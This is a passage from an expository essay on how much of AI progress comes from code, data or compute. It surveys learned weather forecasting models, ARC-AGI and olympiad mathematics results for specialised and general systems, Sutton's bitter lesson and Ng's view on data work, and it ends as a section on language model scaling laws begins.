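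Newer learned models have begun to predict a set of shapes for a protein instead of one. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, does this and learned partly from large numbers of molecular dynamics simulations. If this approach continues to improve, simulation hardware may become more useful as a source of training data, much as laboratories were for AlphaFold.

Researchers still want simulations as well. In July 2025 the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center invited biomedical researchers to apply for free time on an Anton 3, which can simulate microseconds a day for systems of several million atoms, according to *NOW OPEN* (Madrid, 2025). Its results still depend on the force field. In the simulations of FiP35, the protein unfolded at a temperature about 40 degrees higher than in the laboratory, and a faster machine would have produced the same error.

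## Weather forecasting with learned models

Weather services can forecast with a physical simulation or a learned model, and protein researchers have the same choice when they predict a protein's shape. The two methods can be compared more directly in weather because both predict the same quantities, and forecasters can check both every day against the actual weather. But the learned models train on records that a physical model helped produce, so their success also depends on decades of supercomputing.

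### Forecasts from physical equations

Conventional forecasting, known as numerical weather prediction, starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how it will change. The program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture at each point. It uses equations for fluid motion and heat to calculate the change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. Some processes, such as those in a single thundercloud, may be smaller than the gap between grid points, so modellers approximate their average effect with formulas called parameterisations.

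A finer grid captures smaller weather systems but takes much more computation. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points. The time step must also halve to keep the calculation stable, so the computation rises by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, as Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2008) explain in *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather*. In practice they expect a factor of about 8 each time the horizontal spacing halves, because the vertical grid is already fine enough. At that rate, going from a 12-kilometre grid to a 1-kilometre grid, which can represent individual storm cells, takes 12³ = 1,728 times the computation.

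*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power meanwhile rose about a hundredfold per decade, through both better processors and more of them.

Finer grids used only part of the increase in computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran its main global model at about 25 kilometres in 2008 and 16 kilometres in 2015. By the factor-of-8 rule, that change needed about 4 times the computation, while computing power at the general pace would have grown about 25-fold. Much of the rest could go to calculating better starting states and to running ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states that show how uncertain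 the outcome is.

Forecasters call the starting state of a forecast an analysis. ECMWF produces it with a method called 4D-Var. The method runs the physical model over a window of about 12 hours, compares the result with observations from that window, and adjusts the starting state until the two agree as closely as possible, which takes around 100 iterations. ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in 1997, and it let forecasters make much better use of satellite data. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere had been clearly worse than those for the north, but after 1999 they became almost as good.

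That improvement needed new code, new satellites and a large computer. Bauer and colleagues say the separate contributions of better models, better assimilation and more observations are hard to measure because each makes the others more useful. Thompson, Ge and Manso found a strong correlation between computing power and forecast accuracy, but it cannot separate these contributions either.

### GraphCast and GenCast

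Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) was one of the first learned models to beat the best physical forecasts. The neural network takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. ECMWF's physical model of 2015 needed 1,440 steps of ten minutes each, because longer steps would have made its calculation less accurate or unstable. GraphCast avoids that limit because it is trained to predict six hours ahead in a single step.

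GraphCast's grid has about a million points, 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point. The network transfers these values to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points. Some links join neighbours and others cross large parts of the globe, so information can travel a long way through only 16 layers. The network then transfers the result back to the grid.

The team trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018 against HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, which took about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Most of the combinations where HRES was more accurate were in the stratosphere. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

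To score a forecast, researchers also need a record of what the weather was. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which it had trained, and scored HRES against ECMWF's own analyses. If they had scored HRES against ERA5, it would have shown an error before the forecast began. ERA5 can include observations from up to nine hours after the official start of a forecast, so they chose starting times at which both systems had used the same number of hours of later observations.

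GraphCast produces only one forecast at a time. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, as AlphaFold 3 later did, to turn random noise into a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can produce an ensemble of forecasts. The team compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ECMWF's physical model for 2019, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards an ensemble for being close to the outcome and for spreading no more widely than the uncertainty requires. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Scimex gives 97.2% for the version later published in *Nature*.

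Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast by varying its starting conditions, but this ensemble beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the targets. GenCast was trained on almost the same record as GraphCast. According to CSIRO's *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts*, its training took five days on 32 TPUs, or 160 TPU-days. GraphCast's training took roughly 900 TPU-days. Even if GenCast's chips were somewhat faster, most of its improvement over GraphCast must have come from the new method.

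### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF made its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), fully operational in February 2025. It runs beside the physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The table compares the first operational generation of AIFS with the two Google models:

| System | Training | Time for one forecast | Result against ECMWF's physical forecasts |
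|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPUs for about four weeks | 10 days in under a minute on one TPU | Better than HRES on 90.3% of targets in 2018 |
| GenCast | 32 TPUs for five days | 15 days in 8 minutes on one TPU | Better than the ensemble on 97.4% of targets in 2019 |
| AIFS Single 1.1 | A100 GPUs for about three days | 10 days in 2.5 minutes on one A100 | 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in 2023 |

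The AIFS result comes from *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), which used training data up to 2022. It applies to northern hemisphere forecasts several days ahead, and means that a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. At one day per decade, physical forecasting would need five to ten years to make the same gain, and its computing power would grow 10- to 100-fold in that time. Those years would also bring better satellites and physics, so the growth in computing power isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

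One change to AIFS is a clear case of algorithmic progress. An earlier version often predicted small negative amounts of rain, and too much light rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that replaces negative values with zero, and trained the network with this step in place, so it could produce any negative number for a dry place instead of exactly zero. Rain forecasts improved by about a day over both the earlier version and the IFS. Retrained without the step, the new version did about as well as the old one. For other variables, however, the team attributes most of the improvement to more training data and more recent analyses.

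In July 2025, ECMWF added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared it with the physical ensemble over the year from March 2024. AIFS ENS was up to 25% better for conditions above the ground, and also better for temperature near the ground. It was worse for temperature at a height of about 16 kilometres and, judged against weather stations, for wind near the ground. In the first days of a forecast, AIFS ENS could look worse than the physical ensemble when scored against the physical model's analyses, but this disadvantage disappeared when Lang and Magnusson scored both against direct measurements.

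Version 2 of both AIFS models went live on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF ended its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models at the same time. The new version also forecasts ocean waves. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report wave height errors around 10% smaller than those of the IFS.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs three such systems. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025), Wang, Cui and colleagues describe how they made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model to emulate NOAA's physical Global Forecast System. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the physical system's computing resources, according to Carrier Management (2026). The second is an ensemble of 31 forecasts that stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physical ensemble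 and needs 9% as much computing power, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

By these percentages, the learned model needs about 330 times less computing than the physical model for a single forecast, but only 11 times less for an ensemble. This is partly because NOAA runs its physical ensemble on a coarser grid, so each member already needs less computing. The third system combines the learned and physical ensembles. In early tests it consistently did better than either alone, so the physical forecasts still contain useful information that the learned ones lack.

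### The physical model behind the training data

The main objection to crediting these gains to code is that ECMWF had to produce the ERA5 dataset first. Most of the atmosphere has no instrument in it at any given hour, but a network like GraphCast needs a value at every grid point. ECMWF filled the gaps by using 4D-Var to combine decades of old observations with a 2016 version of its physical model, one 12-hour window at a time.

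Figures from Bauer and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the computation needed to produce GraphCast's training data. In 2015, ECMWF's system used about 650 million grid calculations to fit one 12-hour window, and about 2.9 billion for a detailed ten-day forecast. GraphCast's 39 years of training data contain about 28,500 windows. Fitting them all would take as many calculations as 6,400 ten-day forecasts, or almost nine years of forecasts at two a day. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because ERA5 used a coarser grid than the 2015 forecasts and a calculation in 4D-Var can take more computation than one in a forecast.

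Training the network takes much less energy than producing ERA5. Kleist, a NOAA scientist whom TechSpot cites, pointed out that his agency's savings leave out the energy used for training, which can be roughly estimated for AIFS. Moldovan and colleagues trained with 16 examples at a time and spread each copy of the model over four GPUs. If each copy handled one example, they used 64 GPUs for three days, which is as much GPU time as 110,000 AIFS forecasts. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the energy use of an AIFS forecast at about a thousandth of a conventional one. The final training run would then have used as much energy as 110 conventional forecasts, or about four weeks' supply at four a day. By these figures, ERA5 took tens of times as much energy as the training, although failed experiments would add to both totals.

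There is still a good case for calling the improvement a gain from code. Physical modellers already had the ERA5 archive. As Lam and colleagues note, these modellers had few practical ways to use it to improve their models directly, whereas a learned model can use it to produce better forecasts. ERA5's cost is also shared by all its users, much as AlphaFold shared the cost of measured protein structures with the rest of biology.

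Besides using less compute, learned models can forecast better than the physical model behind their training data. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, which was produced with ECMWF's 2016 model, yet it beat the newer version that was running in 2018. This is possible because observations correct ERA5 in every assimilation window, so its successive states show how the weather actually changed, even where a physical forecast would have drifted away from it.

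AIFS and most similar models still depend on physical models after training, because they start each forecast from an analysis that a physical model helped to make. ECMWF's major update of the IFS for 2026 changed these analyses, and Clare and colleagues found that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when the first version of AIFS started from the new ones. They fixed most of this by training version 2 on a few months of trial data from the updated system, although a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* confirms that version 2 does better than version 1.1 when both start from the new analyses.

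Researchers have tried to remove the physical model altogether. Aardvark Weather, which a group led from Cambridge published in 2025, makes forecasts directly from observations without a conventional analysis. It beat the US physical model on many variables, but it used a much coarser grid than GraphCast's and its training still relied on ERA5. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP uses only observations, both to train and to start a forecast. It has produced useful forecasts up to five days ahead, while the operational AIFS models run to ten days and beyond. Learned forecasts are therefore possible without a physical model, but the best ones still rely on one.

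### Heavy rain and fine detail

GraphCast and AIFS Single tend to produce smooth forecasts that understate extremes because they are trained to minimise mean squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 40 millimetres for one town and none for the other is right half the time and wrong by 40 millimetres in both towns the other half, so its squared errors add up to 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 millimetres for both towns always gives 20² + 20² = 800, which is half the error, even though the storm will not hit both.

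Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast outperformed HRES merely by blurring its forecasts. When they applied the best possible blur to both systems' forecasts, GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring explains very little of its lead. Blurring remains a problem for users who need to know about heavy rain. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS was much better than the IFS at predicting 1 to 10 millimetres of rain but worse above 10. AIFS also predicted too few completely clear or completely overcast skies.

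Ensemble models reduce the blurring because developers can train them on a different score. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, a simple form of the CRPS is:

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

A lower score is better. The first part penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. For either town in the example, two forecasts of 20 millimetres always score 20. Two forecasts drawn at random from the real possibilities, 0 and 40, score 10 on average, so a network trained this way learns to produce sharp alternatives. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on pairs of forecasts with a score of this kind. AIFS ENS runs its network only once per step for each forecast, while a diffusion model like GenCast runs its network many times.

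GenCast also forecast extremes well. In one test, Price and colleagues looked at heatwaves of a severity seen about once in seven years, assuming that preparing for one costs a twentieth of the damage it would otherwise do. GenCast's one-day-ahead forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much to a decision-maker as those from ECMWF's physical ensemble.

The learned models did better than the physical ones on some individual events and worse on others. AIFS predicted the January 2025 snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, although its training data contained nothing similar. AIFS ENS was also closer than the physical ensemble to the temperatures of a French heatwave that April. But when Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain on the southern Alps in a day, both ensembles predicted too little, and AIFS ENS predicted the least. Lang and Magnusson think one likely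 reason is its coarser grid, which has points about 30 kilometres apart, compared with about 9 for the physical ensemble.

GraphCast's coarser grid also accounts for some of the saving in computation. HRES had a grid 2.5 times finer, so by the factor-of-8 rule a physical model on GraphCast's grid would need about a sixteenth of HRES's computation. GraphCast's large-scale forecasts are still more accurate, but HRES uses part of its computation for detail that GraphCast leaves out.

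Adding that detail to a learned model will probably take more hardware. Lam and colleagues chose GraphCast's grid partly because a finer one was hard to fit in their chips' memory, and partly because ERA5 has no finer data. Producing a finer global record would require a finer physical model, and each halving of the grid spacing takes about eight times the computation. Regional models can add detail to one area with less computation. Bris, a Norwegian model, has a fine grid over the Nordic countries and a coarse one elsewhere, and was trained on both ERA5 and detailed regional forecasts. It produces a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on one GPU and already forecasts temperature better than operational physical systems, according to *Beyond Resolution*.

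## Specialised and general systems on the same tests

Chess engines, AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one kind of task, so their history is good evidence only about narrow programs. Comparing specialised and general-purpose systems more directly requires tests that have been used on both. The ARC-AGI puzzles and the International Mathematical Olympiad problems are two such tests with several years of results.

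### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it has not practised. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every square right. *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models* (2024) includes one puzzle whose rule is to remove visual noise and another whose rule is to draw a shape symmetrically around a marker.

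Each puzzle has a different rule, so a program can't succeed by storing old answers. An average online worker solves 77% of the puzzles in one public set, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests and an annual contest. In 2025 it released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. It keeps some puzzles from each version off the internet to check claimed scores. For ARC-AGI-1, scores on these semi-private puzzles are not directly comparable with scores on the public ones, because nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty.

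### Two very small networks

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek's general-purpose R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8%.

HRM consists of two small networks that run at different speeds. The fast network revises its list of numbers twice, using the puzzle and the slow network's current list. The slow network then updates its own list once, using the result. After two of these cycles, the program reads an answer from the slow network's list. It can repeat the process up to 16 times, starting each pass from where the last one ended. Wang and colleagues based the two speeds on the brain, where higher areas combine information over longer periods while lower areas handle details quickly. HRM therefore imitates in software some of the features that people who favour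 better hardware want machines to have.

The training set contained 960 puzzles. For the 400 of these that were also in the test, it included the worked examples but not the answers. The program made about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the grids. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the worked examples, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose examples it has not trained on.

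ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores for HRM of 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.68. Wang and colleagues had compared HRM's 40.3% with 34.5% for o3-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, but the o3-mini score came from the semi-private set, on which HRM scored slightly lower.

ARC Prize also changed one part of HRM at a time to find out why it worked:

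| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two networks | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Training on only the 400 test puzzles' examples | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The two speeds contributed little, although the paper had presented them as the main idea. Repeated refinement contributed much more, especially during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. Extra passes also use more compute, so ARC Prize's figures do not give a compute-equivalent gain, but they remove one apparent piece of evidence for brain-like organisation.

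*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept the repetition but dropped the two speeds. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It stores the question, its current answer, and a list of numbers that serves as its working. The network updates the working six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, so one answer can use the network 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times, equivalent to passing the puzzle through 672 layers.

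TRM scored 44.6% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Larger versions did worse because they overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones. Training took about three days on four H100 GPUs. That is very little compared with general-purpose models, but *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that it was well above the limit for the 2025 ARC contest.

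The figure of 7 million parameters leaves out a large table, in which TRM stores a separate list of numbers to identify each variant of each puzzle. If each list has 512 numbers, the width of the network, then 960 puzzles with 1,000 variants each need about 490 million numbers, or 70 times as many as the network itself. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM scored zero when it received the wrong identifier. The study also found that almost 11 points of TRM's score came from having it solve up to 1,000 variants of a puzzle and taking a vote.

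Even among grid puzzles, no single version of TRM was best at everything. Jolicoeur-Martineau raised its score on very hard Sudokus from 74.7% to 87.4% by replacing attention, the part of a transformer that compares positions with each other. The same change cut its ARC-AGI-1 score to 29.6% and left it unable to solve any test mazes. R1 and the other general-purpose models in her comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes, so the small networks were clearly better at these tasks. But a conventional Sudoku program also solves such puzzles, and Wang and colleagues used one to measure how hard they were.

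### General-purpose models on ARC-AGI-2

In May 2025, no general-purpose model had a meaningful score on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as noise. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| HRM | June 2025 | 2% | $1.68 |
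| Berman's program using Grok 4 | September 2025 | 29.4% | about $30 |
| TRM | October 2025 | 7.8%, public puzzles | about $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's program using Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | – |

The costs for TRM and Berman's program are the totals in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, divided by 120 puzzles. The December figures come from Longterm Wiki's copy of an ARC Prize post. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6's cost per puzzle only as "negligible".

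By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 cost about as much per puzzle as TRM and scored nearly five times as high. However, the prices cover different things. HRM's price includes training, because it has to learn from each puzzle's examples before it can answer, and TRM works the same way. A general-purpose model is already trained, at far greater cost, and the developer spreads that cost over all its customers. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

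Specialised systems could still do better on a very small budget. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize attributes the winning scores in both 2024 and 2025 partly to training on many variants and adapting the network to each puzzle during the test.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the earlier jump on ARC-AGI-1 to more compute at test time, when a model works on its answer, rather than to ever larger training runs. This required new training methods and more compute per question, but not machines of the kind Shainline proposes. The scores can't show how much of the gain came from better code, because developers changed their methods and their spending at the same time.

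High ARC-AGI scores are also weaker evidence of breadth than they might seem. By the end of 2025, the four largest AI developers had all reported ARC-AGI scores when launching models, so they had a reason to prepare for the test. A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. A general-purpose model can also score poorly, as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did in October 2026 with 1.9%, less than TRM.

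### One model in two surrounding programs

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

To play such a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long.

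| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from runs at different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, Astra scored 35.9 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, and the run cost a third less. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra in the Provider Adapter scored much higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and for less money. Astra did not come close to 98% in the Standard harness at any effort setting, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level might have no finite value.

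Only the code around the model differed, though the comparison may exaggerate that code's importance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company's models train with their earlier reasoning available. Running them in a harness that discards this reasoning puts them in unfamiliar conditions, much like running a modern SAT solver on a Pentium III.

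OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

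Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test's format. ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness" shows why. It put as much human intelligence as possible into the surrounding program and scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games without such help.

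Astra was also a much better model than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combined the effects of a new model and a new harness.

Independent programmers had already reached similar scores with weaker models. In July 2026 one of them reported that his program, baseline1, had scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for a total of $400, or $16 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Baseline1 has a language model write a Python simulation of each game, check it against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. The score is self-reported and the public games differ from Astra's,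 so the two results are not directly comparable.

Astra can now write much of this machinery without being told how. In a third harness, which lets it run code, it wrote parsers, search programs and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finding program, added combat rules and then modelled the guards' patrols.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind built two specialised systems for such problems.

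AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, solves only geometry problems. A conventional program first applies built-in rules to deduce everything it can from the problem statement. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model of 151 million parameters adds a point or line to the diagram, and the program tries again. For example, if the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two matching halves.

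DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's model on 100 million artificial examples, made by applying the deduction program to random diagrams. Generating them took three days on 100,000 processors. To solve problems within the time limit, AlphaGeometry needed four V100 GPUs and 250 ordinary processors per problem. It solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program in DeepMind's tests.

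Much of this performance did not need a neural network. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues combined a similar set of deduction rules with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. Their program solved 21 of the same 30 problems on a laptop, with five minutes for each. This is one of the clearest cases of a large gain on cheap hardware from better use of known algorithms.

AlphaProof covers a wider range of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by trial and error much as AlphaZero did, except that its reward came from completing a valid proof instead of winning a game. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. The main training run took roughly 80,000 TPU-days.

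At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and the hardest solutions took up to three days. During that time AlphaProof trained further on variants of the problem at hand, as the ARC specialists do with their puzzles.

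A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Unlike the previous year's systems, these general-purpose models read the problems in ordinary language, without translators, and wrote all their proofs within the students' time limit. The IMO's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its model's. The problems change every year, so the seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress.

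Google trains and runs Gemini on TPUs, and OpenAI mainly uses GPUs. Neither company published how much compute its olympiad entry needed, so the general-purpose models may have matched the specialists only by using far more compute.

By 2026 OpenAI was citing research problems instead of school competitions. It says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. AlphaProof's method still has one advantage in such work, which is that a computer can check its Lean proofs without the expert needed to check a proof in ordinary language.

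### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a general explanation for results like these. He argued that building in human knowledge of a domain helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods that rely on such knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most. His examples included Deep Blue, which relied on massive search, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

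Hardware is important to Sutton's argument because he needs computation to become cheaper. Unlike the hardware argument, his does not require individual devices to become more complex or to connect in a new way. It also implies that code written for one domain will lose its lead, even if it brings large gains for a while.

Programs written around general-purpose models fit this pattern well. Berman's program raised Grok 4's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 16.0% to 29.4% in September 2025, and Poetiq's program reached 54% in December. By the following July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% without either program. On ARC-AGI-3, baseline1 reported a score of 99.0% only seven weeks before ARC Prize listed Astra's result.

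HRM and TRM are a weaker test of the lesson because they never led in accuracy. o3 scored 53.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in May 2025, before either network appeared, and Grok 4 was ahead of TRM on ARC-AGI-2 when Jolicoeur-Martineau published her results. HRM and TRM's scores were remarkable for such small networks. The networks also contain little human knowledge of the puzzles beyond the assumption that rotating or recolouring a grid leaves the rule essentially the same.

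In the early history of ARC-AGI, adding computation was not enough. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers made language models vastly larger, but the best score on the first version rose only to 33%. Rapid progress came after they found ways to make good use of computation while a model was answering. This is consistent with Sutton's argument for methods that can use more computation, which doesn't reduce progress to hardware because somebody still has to invent the methods.

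In mathematics, AlphaGeometry relied heavily on domain knowledge, but general-purpose models reached gold-medal level across the whole olympiad within about 18 months. That supports Sutton's lesson, although without figures for compute nobody can tell how much of the improvement compute explains. The lesson concerns the long run, as Sinha's laptop program illustrates. On a fixed, modest machine, built-in knowledge can help a great deal, as it did when facts about Go reduced KataGo's training compute by a factor of 2.6. Stockfish, whose network is designed around the way chess pieces move, is still among the best chess programs.

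### Breadth through data work

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that large language models are more general than earlier systems because they trained on the public web. But developers have now used nearly all the open information there, and he argues that further progress comes from laborious work on one domain after another.

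To improve a model in a narrow area, such as a niche of healthcare or a particular programming language, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data, then remove duplicates, clean up poor text and rephrase passages before training. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng contrasts this with people, who have read and practised far less but can handle a much wider range of tasks.

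Google's account of its 2025 olympiad result partly supports him. The company gave Gemini extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general advice on approaching IMO problems. But OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose training methods and more computation during the test, not from a method specific to the olympiad.

The ARC-AGI results also fit Ng's account, because models scored far lower on each new version of the test than on the one before. The same version of o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness accounts for some of the second drop, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol stayed below the estimated human average on the public games. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook a new game for one from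 their training, and could complete a level without learning how the game worked.

Astra is harder to fit into this account. It solved hidden games without instructions, and in the Provider Adapter harness it used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. Ng could reply that Astra's developers may have trained it on many similar games, and the scores can't rule this out. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. A stronger test of Ng's view would use a kind of task that no developer had had time to prepare for.

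If Ng is right, much of the progress that forecasters credit to code or compute came from data. Making systems broader would then take separate work in each new domain, but it would not depend on new hardware. Ng expects rapid progress to continue in this piecemeal way. He suggests that people generalise better partly because they learn continuously from feedback and may represent images and other non-text information better, though mechanisms that nobody yet understands may also be involved. The hardware argument would be stronger if some of those mechanisms depended on the physical structure of the brain, but Ng does not claim that they do.

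## Language models and the share of their progress that comes from code

Language models are the main test of the claim that broad intelligence needs new hardware. One trained model can translate, write programs, answer medical questions and solve mathematics problems. Developers train such models on GPUs and TPUs, not on the kind of machine Shainline proposes.

Language models are trained mostly by predicting the next token in a passage and adjusting their parameters to reduce the error. Most studies of progress use this error because researchers can measure it the same way for a network from 2012 and one from 2023. It captures only a narrow part of what a general system can do, but no test of broader ability goes back to 2012.

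### What more compute buys

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the constants of the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β while developing a model called Chinchilla. With their constants, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, a developer who divides the compute C in the best way between size and data gets:

L − 1.69 = (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

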